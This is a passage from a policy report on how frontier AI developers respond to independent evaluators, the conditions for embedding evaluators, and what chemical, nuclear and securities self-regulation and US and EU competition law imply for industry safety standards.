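| Of those, findings with a specific, proportionate and documented company response | 25 |
| Findings without one | 154 |

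Companies had no documented response to 86% of the significant findings. A response counted only if the company took a specific measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and publicly said it was responding to the finding. Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some form, but only one case involved binding action.

The true share of findings that got no response must be lower than 86%, perhaps much lower, but nobody outside the companies can work it out. The 154 would include any jailbreak that a company fixed quietly to avoid advertising it to attackers, and any problem that a company had already planned to fix for other reasons and so did not credit to the evaluator.

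A developer could answer many of these doubts with little effort by publishing a short note for each serious finding, even if the note only explains why the developer decided to do nothing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a more thorough procedure. The developer would document what it did and why, and send this to both the evaluator and a body that supervises evaluators. The evaluator would then retest the model to check whether the fix worked and whether it had broken anything else.

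### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to that of its own staff. In response, the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for evaluation organisations, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) contains five conditions:

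- **Independence.** Developers should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. Evaluators should keep full editorial control.
- **Several viewpoints.** Each developer should embed more than one organisation, and evaluators should be free to report disagreements among themselves or with the company's staff.
- **Openness.** Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company may remove only certain sensitive material, within a time limit, and evaluators should be able to speak directly to its board.
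- **Protection from retaliation.** A company should not be able to sue evaluators or cut off their funding because it dislikes their conclusions.
- **Access.** Evaluators should have the same systems, data and offices as senior employees who do similar work, and be able to talk privately with staff.

The first embedded arrangement appears to fall short of the first condition. Anthropic announced in mid-September that it would embed evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a business relationship with Anthropic that involves promoting Anthropic's tools to companies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that neither firm's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. OpenAI followed in November with what Zvi, in *AI #195*, called "somewhat embedded evaluators". The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September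 2026 also includes a voluntary pledge to have an independent outsider check safety practices.

Evaluators told NPR that developers largely dictate the terms of testing. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, the biosecurity group, five business days to test a version of its Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit that schedule, but then got only four days. Palisade Research, another evaluation group, said that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and argued that only a legal requirement would change this. An evaluator that refuses poor terms may lose access, and the developer can then look for a less demanding evaluator.

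Because of AEF-1, a standard of minimum working conditions that several evaluation organisations have adopted, the public knows that SecureBio had four days for its evaluation. The standard includes questions about the conditions of each evaluation and states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. It did not get SecureBio more time, but it lets readers compare the four days with that figure.

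The evaluator METR obtained better terms. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it non-public information for a May 2026 report on frontier risks and let it publish without their approval. Even so, METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission. It has also disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it a reason to maintain good relations with developers, and that some of its staff have close friends or partners who work for them.

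Some agreements let the developer block publication of an adverse report, so the public learns only that a review took place. This can persuade a nervous company to agree to its first review, but it also lets the company withhold the findings that outsiders most need.

Evaluators also have an interest in the outcome, because their organisations would gain work and influence if developers accepted the five conditions. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the Belfer study, signed the letter. But developers write rules for these examinations too. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, published in May 2026, recommends how to design them.

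### What unverified standards can and cannot change

A standard can change companies' visible conduct even if nobody verifies compliance. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, so a company that promised one and didn't publish it can be criticized, and after Seoul a number of companies wrote one for the first time. Reviewers could also object to the loss of the pause pledges because the companies had put them in writing. Stelling and colleagues found it hard to tell justified revisions from ones that weakened a framework when companies published no log of their changes. A forum could easily ask its members for such logs.

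Unverified promises have less effect on conduct that outsiders can't see, such as how well a company guards its model weights or how hard it tries to draw dangerous abilities out of a model. A careless company can publish the same assurances as a careful one, so the careful one gets no credit for its extra work and its rivals have no firm grounds for relying on its promises.

In the earlier example, a developer would test for an extra month only if it was more than two-thirds sure that its rival would do the same. Suppose it is 60% sure. If the rival would sign a promise to wait whether or not it meant to keep it, the signature leaves that figure at 60%. Now suppose an evaluator inside the rival reports whether the extra tests are under way, and is right 90% of the time. After a favourable report, the developer's confidence rises to

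$$\frac{0.6\times 0.9}{0.6\times 0.9+0.4\times 0.1}\approx 93\%,$$

and it waits too. But if the evaluator depends on the rival and reports favourably in 70% of the cases where the tests are not happening, the 0.1 becomes 0.7 and the result is only 66%, just too low. The evaluator's independence therefore decides whether the check is worth anything to other developers. An honest check can also bring bad news, and a developer that learns its rival is not waiting has a reason to stop waiting as well.

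Even a reliable evaluator can only report what it finds. Someone must also be able to require the developer to fix the problem, or delay the release until it has. The chief executives who invited evaluators in can still decide what to do with the findings, and they can end the arrangement if the findings become too damaging.

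## How other industries enforced standards they set themselves

An evaluator inside an AI company may discover that the company skipped a test, but cannot make the company run it. Chemical manufacturers, nuclear utilities and stockbrokers have had to decide how to treat companies that break their industry's own rules. The chemical manufacturers relied mostly on persuasion. The utilities shared their safety grades among their chief executives, and the brokers set up a body that can fine its members or put them out of business.

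### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), cite polls in which favourable opinion of the US industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another, so a careful company could not repair its reputation alone. Jennifer Nash found that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public sees as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

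The industry's main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded at the end of the 1980s with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have certain staff and procedures, but did not limit what they could emit. One code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

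Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. In the early years, companies did not have to have an outsider check it. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so. It relied on thousands of meetings a year, at which leading companies could put pressure on weaker ones. A member of its board described this approach as gentle persuasion with no force behind it.

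In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, tested whether members kept their commitments. It telephoned 192 participating plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered all nine questions. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

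### Measuring whether members polluted less

US law requires plants that handle large amounts of listed toxic chemicals to report their emissions every year, whether or not their owners belong to Responsible Care, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Responsible Care had 130 members in 1990 and 160 by 1996, but its members were large and owned about a third of the plants.

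King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, using the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. That threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so those amounts count equally. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below that level.

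Companies that polluted heavily for their size and type were more likely to be members. They had good reasons to join, so this doesn't show that the programme made them pollute more. They had the most to learn from others, and after an accident they could cite their membership as evidence that they had followed accepted practice. King and Lenox compare this use of membership to a smokescreen, because it makes it harder for outsiders to tell good companies from bad ones.

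A fairer test is whether members improved faster than non-members after joining. King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by almost half over the decade, but after 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly, by drawing critics' attention to companies outside it. The difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between companies, but few companies joined or left during the period, so there was little data for estimating the effect of membership this way.

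Comparing rates of improvement does not fully account for differences in which companies join. A company that expects trouble cutting its pollution may join to get help, and it would improve slowly with or without the programme. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, describes how researchers can use outside influences on membership to separate its effect from a company's reasons for joining. Suppose local regulators in New Jersey are pressing Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. The pressure makes Dow more likely to join Responsible Care, which would cover all its plants, including one in Louisiana, but gives Dow no direct reason to change the Louisiana plant's emissions. The method assumes that cleaner technology developed in New Jersey does not spread to Louisiana, which may not always be true.

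Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, estimate that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. The published study covers 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equalled roughly four years of progress. But the size of the effect is uncertain. The working paper, which used 2,735 plants and measured pollution relative to the number of employees, found no average reduction among members, and found an increase of 7% to 9% in only some of its calculations. The evidence that membership failed to cut pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made pollution worse.

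Accidents followed a different pattern. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), a companion study of 2,963 plants over the same years, estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which matches members with similar non-members, gives a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15% if both methods start from the same accident rate. Even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

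The most likely reason for the contrast is who bears the harm. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, so companies had their own reasons to use what they learned about safety from other members. Most of the harm from routine emissions falls on people outside the plant. AI developers likewise bear much of the harm when a model is stolen but little of the harm when one is misused, so shared guidance may improve security more than it reduces misuse, unless someone enforces it.

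### When outside auditors arrived

*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes how the association eventually brought in outsiders. A voluntary review by other companies began in 1996, but the reviewers checked only whether a company had suitable management systems, not its emissions or compliance with the law. In 2002 the association decided to require certification by independent auditors. The audits started in 2005, and every member had to complete one by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years.

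Critics had helped bring this about. Andrew King said that, according to a federal report, his research with Michael Lenox had played a direct role in improving Responsible Care (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). When the findings attracted attention in 2002, Terry Yosie defended Responsible Care by pointing to a new management system and a compulsory security programme that outsiders would verify (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

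Later studies tested whether certification worked by comparing the change in members' performance after 2005 with the change at similar plants outside the programme. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period. These results don't rule out a small benefit.

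Third-party evaluators may not solve the problem by themselves. The chemical auditors certified that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and checking its progress, not that it polluted less than others. Similarly, an AI auditor could be completely independent and still make little difference if it confirms only that a developer has a frontier safety framework and a committee to oversee it.

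Membership may also have had less room to reduce accidents. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues found no general benefit of membership between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that the gains came in the programme's early years, or that non-members later caught up.

The law was also catching up with the codes. Government rules covered only 13% of the activities that Responsible Care required in 1988, but 75% by 2002, according to figures cited by Vidovic and colleagues. By then, companies had to do much of what the programme required anyway, and some members had started to distance themselves from it. A standard that goes beyond existing practice when it is written can end up only recording what companies already do if nobody revises it.

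### Nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. That December, the nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and set standards above the legal minimum. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) continued to license and inspect the plants. Political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one utility's reactor could ruin the others.

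The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered the institute as a possible model for the oil industry and gave the fullest description of how it worked. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO inspected each site every 24 months with a team of about 20 people. About a third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were staff from other utilities who joined for that one inspection. An inspection took five or six weeks, two of them at the plant. The team looked at equipment, training and radiation exposure, and watched operators respond to simulated emergencies.

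INPO then gave the site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% of sites received a 1, 40% to 50% received a 2, and 10% to 15% received a 3 or 4. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the 26 chief executives and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO publicly congratulated only the sites with a 1.

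These meetings gave chief executives a personal reason to know what was happening in their reactors. Michael Morris, chairman of the utility American Electric Power, said he always had a clear picture of the two nuclear units at the company's Cook station but a less clear picture of two of its coal-fired units. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), which quotes him, attributes INPO's success to executives' involvement and to private, highly critical inspections, rather than to federal authority or costly penalties.

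But a bad grade also cost money. The utilities insured their plants through a company they owned jointly, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which could see the grades and charged less for sites with good ones. No utility had left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight, and would have risked losing its cover.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could order a plant to close. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) kept its reports confidential, but it met the NRC four times a year and warned it about serious problems at particular plants. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A utility that ignored its peers knew that they could get the NRC to step in.

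### What happened at Peach Bottom

The best-known test of INPO's power involved Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The oil spill commission presents the case as the moment when INPO showed its strength. By the commission's account, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems, their concerns led the NRC to shut the plant, and several executives later lost their jobs because of INPO's criticism.

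In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote Philadelphia Electric a letter that gives a less flattering chronology. Austin (1988), an executive at the company, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

| Date | Event at Peach Bottom |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds that performance is declining and tells the chief executive |
| December 1985 | INPO inspects again and gives the plant its lowest grade, a 5 |
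| June 1986 | The NRC fines the company $200,000 for errors by operators |
| October 1986 | INPO finds some improvement and raises the grade to 4 |
| March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut after reports that operators slept on duty |
| September 1987 | INPO again gives the plant a 5 |
| January 1988 | INPO tells the company's board that the managers responsible are still in charge |

The plant therefore kept running for about 15 months after an inspection gave it a 5, the lowest possible grade, even though the commission says that a 5 triggers a shutdown. Six engineers whom Philadelphia Electric had hired from General Electric to improve conduct in the control room made the reports that led to the shutdown. They told the company's managers what they saw, and when nothing changed they told the NRC. In later interviews, someone alleged that everyone in the control room had once been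 asleep at the same time. Operators had also played video games there and fought with rubber bands. INPO's inspectors had found weak supervision and poor attitudes, but Pate's chronology doesn't mention sleeping operators until after the shutdown.

INPO was more effective once the plant was closed. A panel of experts from other utilities objected to the company's recovery plan because it blamed the operators and ignored the executives above them. The company refused to let INPO read its internal investigation until Pate insisted. In January 1988, he asked the company to send his letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the head of the NRC, and supplied copies for every member of its board. Executives would find it harder to ignore all these recipients than a private grade.

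The Peach Bottom case supports Rees's emphasis on the regulator more than the view that peer pressure was enough. INPO's private warnings over more than two years did not change how the company ran the plant, and neither did the NRC's fine. The NRC's order to shut the plant down did. Employees willing to report their own workplace were at least as important as INPO or the NRC.

### How much of the safety gain belongs to INPO

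The US nuclear industry has far fewer emergency shutdowns than it did in the 1980s, and the commission reports that the industry's rate of collective radiation accidents has fallen by a factor of six. The commission gives INPO part of the credit, and Rees also judged the institute highly successful.

It is hard to say how large that part is. Researchers could compare chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care, but every US nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so there was no outside group for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger make the same point about concentrated industries generally, where almost all companies join a self-regulation programme at the same time. INPO's effect is also hard to separate from the effects of utilities' growing experience and the government's enforcement of its own rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised some of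 INPO's inspections as not sceptical enough and asked whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial.

INPO's methods are a plausible cause of some of the improvement. Experienced operators examined every plant in detail and shared what they learned with the others, and chief executives had to answer to one another for poor results. In the report's terms, this was mainly levelling up, because plants with poor grades faced the most pressure. It was also expensive, as INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million in 2010, nearly 100 times what the Frontier Model Forum spent in its first full year.

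### Securities dealers and the SEC

American securities dealers have given a private regulator much stronger legal powers. The Maloney Act of 1938 allowed them to form associations supervised by the federal markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered as one in 1939. In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to become the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is reportedly the model for the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning.

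Membership in FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, was voluntary at first, though members could refuse outsiders the discounts they gave one another. Since 1983 federal law has required almost every firm that trades securities with the public to join. FINRA draws on the industry's expertise to write rules for its members, but must submit them to the SEC, which usually publishes them for comment and can reject them. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

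FINRA employs its own examiners to inspect firms. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm and bar individuals from the industry. In 2021 it ordered the trading company Robinhood to pay about $70 million over misleading information, system failures and other breaches. A firm that disagrees with a penalty can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Expulsion is a serious threat because a firm generally can't deal with the public unless it is a member, whereas a chemical company expelled from Responsible Care could have kept making chemicals.

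The NASD already had most of these powers when it failed badly in the 1990s. It ran the Nasdaq stock market and regulated the dealers who traded there. At the time, share prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published evidence that dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8, for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares.

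This mattered because dealers earn the difference between the prices at which they buy and sell a share. If they avoid odd eighths, that difference is at least a quarter of a dollar. An investor who bought 1,000 shares from a dealer and sold them back at unchanged prices would lose at least $250. If competition had narrowed the difference to an eighth, the loss would have been $125.

The SEC's investigation, published in August 1996, found that the NASD had known of evidence for this pricing convention since 1990 but had not investigated it properly. The association had also neglected to enforce rules requiring dealers to honour their quotes and report trades on time, and dealers had too much influence over how it regulated them. The SEC censured the NASD, which agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. The association also separated its regulatory arm from the market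 and gave people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board.

The NASD had inspectors and penalties, but it did not use them against its most influential members, who profited from the practice it should have stopped. Two academics found evidence of the practice in trading data, and a government agency with authority over the NASD forced it to reform. A private regulator with strong powers therefore also needs a supervisor, and outsiders need enough information to notice when it is failing.

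### Comparing the three systems

| | Responsible Care | INPO | NASD and FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Self-assessment; outside audits of management systems from 2005 | Staff and employees of other utilities, every 24 months | The body's own examiners |
| Sanctions | Expulsion possible, but never used by 2000 | Embarrassment before peers, higher premiums, a report to the regulator | Fines, suspension and expulsion |
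| Cost of leaving | Loss of the trade association's services and label | Possible loss of insurance | Loss of the right to deal with the public |
| Shared reputation | Strong, because the public could not tell companies apart | Very strong, because one accident could threaten every plant | Weaker, because customers can move between firms |
| Government backstop | Agencies enforced environmental laws, but not the codes | The NRC could close a plant | The SEC reviews rules and penalties and can discipline the body |

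Chemical companies' reputations were closely tied together, which gave them a reason to create Responsible Care, but shared reputation alone did not produce good enforcement. The public could more easily see whether a company was a member than what it emitted, so members could benefit from the programme's good name without much effort. King and Lenox argue that a trade association can protect its members by changing how people see a problem instead of fixing it. They conclude that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders".

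The three industries differed more in how hard it was for a company to leave. The law required brokers to be members to do business. Nuclear utilities needed insurance, and their insurer made it very difficult to leave INPO. Both had to stay and face their inspectors, so neither system relied on the companies' goodwill.

A government backstop also depends on the agency continuing to do its job. The oil spill commission describes two cases in which officials left too much to industry. In 2004 the SEC set up a voluntary programme under which large investment banks assessed their own risks. It ended the programme four years later, during the financial crisis, and the SEC's chairman called it "fundamentally flawed". The Environmental Protection Agency likewise held off regulating coal ash after power companies offered a voluntary plan. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released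 more than a billion gallons of ash and water. The voluntary plan had helped to forestall a law, as the bargaining models predict, but had not removed the danger.

### Where AI developers differ

Nuclear inspectors work at fixed sites with a small number of known reactor designs, and lessons from one plant often apply to another for decades. AI developers release new models every few months and change how they train, test and protect them. An inspection every two years would miss several generations of models. A standards body could inspect before each major release and write rules about how developers test instead of naming particular tests. But such rules could have the same weakness as Responsible Care, which required companies to have procedures but didn't require particular results.

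AI also has no settled measure of harm. King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's claims because the law made members and non-members report emissions of the same chemicals. They warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI researchers have no such data, and developers' evaluations are hard to compare. The worst harms are rare or have not happened yet, so an industry could go years without a disaster through either caution or luck. If every developer had to report incidents and near-misses in the same form, outsiders would at least have something to compare.

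The chief executives of six frontier developers can hold one another to account more easily than 26 chief executives can, let alone the thousands of firms that belong to FINRA. But confidentiality is harder with so few members. INPO removes the plant's name when it circulates a lesson, and with 66 sites the others may not guess which one it was, whereas six developers often could. A small body is also likely to depend heavily on each member's fees, which makes expelling one harder on the rest.

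Rivalry between AI developers is probably the greatest obstacle to copying INPO. Many nuclear utilities had regional monopolies and sold electricity at regulated prices, so an engineer on loan from one utility could inspect another's reactor without learning how to take its customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's next model would learn a great deal that OpenAI could use. Even in the oil industry, the federal official in charge of offshore drilling warned that companies might not want inspectors to see their proprietary technology.

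Securities firms also compete hard, but they submit to inspection because the law requires it and the examiners don't work for a rival. That arrangement would suit AI developers better than peer inspection, although the failure of the National Association of Securities Dealers shows that rivals can still share interests that conflict with their customers'. Frontier developers could have a similar shared interest in light testing, which would let all of them release models sooner.

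Insurance would also work differently for AI developers. The utilities' joint insurer covered damage to their own plants, so it shared their financial interest in preventing accidents. A policy that covered only an AI developer's own losses would reward the developer for protecting its data centres and model files, but not for making its models less useful to someone building a weapon. Insurance would reward that only if developers were liable for harm to other people and insurers could tell careful developers from careless ones.

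## What competition law lets developers agree on

The Justice Department brought an antitrust case against leading Nasdaq dealers who had avoided odd-eighth quotes, and the industry paid about $1 billion to settle investors' claims. Even an unwritten custom can be an unlawful agreement, and an agreement is much easier to prove when it is written down as a safety standard. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) reports that Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 to explain which kinds of safety coordination the law permits.

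### How courts judge agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on the subject, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", which means the parties cannot defend the agreement by explaining why they made it. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists four of these: price-fixing, dividing up markets, rigging bids and restricting output.

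Section 1 does not cover a company that acts alone. A developer can decide to test every model for ten weeks and say so publicly, but it takes on legal risk if it promises a rival that it will do so in return for the same promise.

| Members agree to | What a US court would ask | Closest precedents | Likely position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange safety findings | Does the information reveal prices, capabilities or launch plans? | *Gypsum* (1978) | Technical warnings are usually lawful |
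| Adopt a common test | Is it voluntary, and did interested companies control the vote? | *Consolidated Metal* and *Allied Tube* (both 1988) | Usually lawful if the process is fair |
| Refuse to deal with companies that fail it | Do the members control something their rivals need? | *Radiant Burners* (1961), *Northwest Wholesale* (1985) | Uncertain, and risky for powerful members |
| Delay training or release together | Is this simply a limit on output? | *Professional Engineers* (1978) | May be illegal whatever the reason |

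These cases involved products such as wallboard, gas burners and electrical conduit, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork.

### Exchanging findings

In *United States v. United States Gypsum*, the Supreme Court wrote that exchanging information, even about prices, is not always harmful. Whether it is harmful depends mostly on the structure of the industry and the type of information. Frontier AI has few competitors, which makes exchanging sensitive information riskier because each company can easily adjust its plans to what it learns about a rival.

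Sharing a jailbreak that defeats everyone's safeguards reveals little to rivals about prices or launches. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share antitrust enforcement, said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. In 2015, Congress exempted the sharing of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures from antitrust law. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in applying this exemption to safety research but thinks Congress should add an explicit AI provision.

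The results of dangerous-capability evaluations are harder to classify because they can contain both a safety warning and commercially sensitive information. Developers could reduce the legal risk by giving the full results to a third-party evaluator, which would pass on only the warning. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025.

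### Adopting a common test

The American Petroleum Institute took a long time to certify a new type of rod for oil wells, and the manufacturer sued. In *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute*, a federal appeals court sided with the institute. The court reasoned that a trade association may evaluate products and publish its opinion if it does not force anyone to follow it. That reasoning covers most of what the Frontier Model Forum publishes.

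Companies can still break the law by manipulating the process that sets a test. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head*, a fire-safety association was voting on whether its electrical code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires. Makers of steel conduit and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies had followed the letter of the association's rules, but the Supreme Court let stand a $3.8 million verdict, which the law tripled. The Court said standard-setting can benefit competition when it rests on objective expert judgement and its procedures prevent bias by companies that want to stifle rivals.

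An AI test is not suspect under competition law just because it is demanding. A forum's test would be much easier to defend if the forum could show technical reasons for each requirement and had let affected companies comment before the vote.

### Refusing to deal with companies that fail

A test has more force if developers lose business by failing it. The American Gas Association tested gas burners and put a seal on those that passed. Radiant Burners, whose product did not get the seal, alleged that the tests were not objective and that utilities had agreed not to supply gas for unapproved burners. The Supreme Court let the case proceed and treated such a boycott as illegal per se. It later limited that approach, in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery*, mainly to groups that have market power or control something their competitors need.

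Amazon, Google and Microsoft all belong to the forum and run the largest cloud services. If they agreed not to host any model that failed the forum's test, a small developer might have nowhere to sell its model. Each company could adopt the same policy on its own with much less legal risk.

Open-weight developers publish their models for others to download, so they cannot monitor every user or withdraw a model once people have copied it. A rule requiring developers to do both would exclude every open-weight model, including harmless ones. A court applying the rule of reason could ask whether a narrower rule, such as one that applied only above a capability threshold, would work as well.

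Critics suspect that the purpose of such agreements is to exclude competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece, argues that heavy regulation would stop new companies from growing and that open models may be the greatest long-term challenge to Anthropic and OpenAI. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. A rule written to stop a dangerous model may have the same wording as one written to stop a competitor, so evidence of who wrote it and why matters.

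### Delaying training or release together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called "coordinated pausing" in 2023. When a model fails a dangerous-capability evaluation, its developer stops working on it and notifies the others, which pause work on similar models. They resume once the danger has been investigated and reduced to an agreed level. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, assesses the legal risk of the scheme's different versions:

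- If each developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure, there is little risk because there is no agreement.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend. But one company's failure would still stop another's work.
- If the developers sign a pausing agreement with one another, a court might treat it as a bare limit on output and condemn it per se.

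An agreement meant to improve safety may still violate competition law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the "basic policy of the Sherman Act". Engineers may agree on what makes a bridge safe, but they can't justify refusing to compete by arguing that competition makes bridges unsafe.

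Developers who agree to wait because racing is dangerous seem to be making the argument the engineers lost. An agreement not to release models that give a specified level of biological help without certain filters is closer to a product standard, though it may also delay a launch. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient toward monitored pauses triggered by evaluations, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who are not party to any transaction, but no developer can count on that leniency.

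### Protection for standards bodies

Standards bodies can themselves be liable under competition law. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), volunteers at the society, one of whom worked for Hydrolevel's competitor, helped produce an official letter implying that Hydrolevel's boiler safety device was dangerous. The Supreme Court held the society liable.

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards bodies some antitrust protection. Courts must judge their standards work under the rule of reason. A body that notifies the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of starting the work also pays only actual damages if it loses, rather than triple damages. The act does not cover price-fixing agreements or exchanges of cost or price information that isn't needed to develop the standard.

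A body qualifies only if it makes voluntary consensus standards through a process that has openness, a balance of interests, due process, a way to appeal, and consensus. Balance means that no single interest group dominates. Consensus means general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after the body has considered objections. The Frontier Model Forum would probably not qualify as it stands, because its members control its board.

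The protection covers only the organisation and its full-time staff, so competing companies that take part can still owe triple damages. An older law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, similarly protects companies in joint research ventures, and joint work on evaluations might qualify. But Felstead notes that this law excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would not protect an agreement to pause.

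### Where EU law differs

EU competition law can apply to American developers that do business in Europe, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examines fourteen forms of cooperation between AI companies under Article 101 of the EU treaty, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition.

They concluded that a voluntary standard that competes with several others is usually safe under competition law. A standard likely to dominate the market can still fall outside the prohibition if members remain free to depart from it, competitors can take part fairly, the procedure is open and transparent, and everyone can use the standard on fair terms. A forum may require participants to be technically competent, but openly excluding newcomers or companies from certain countries would be discriminatory.

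A rule that withholds products or research from the public is much riskier. Hua and Belfield warn that it could be a restriction "by object", meaning that regulators need not show an actual effect on competition. Unlike the American per se rule, EU law lets companies argue even then that the benefits justify the agreement. They must show that consumers share those benefits and that no milder restriction, such as releasing research in redacted form, would achieve them. This is difficult in practice, because the benefit of keeping research from a hypothetical attacker is harder to measure than that of a longer-lasting smoke alarm.

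### The dispute over a waiver

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that frontier developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on development. A model that reached a certain capability would have to pass specified checks before it could be developed further or released. Companies might also limit the computing power used in training, or the use of AI to improve AI. He wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express.

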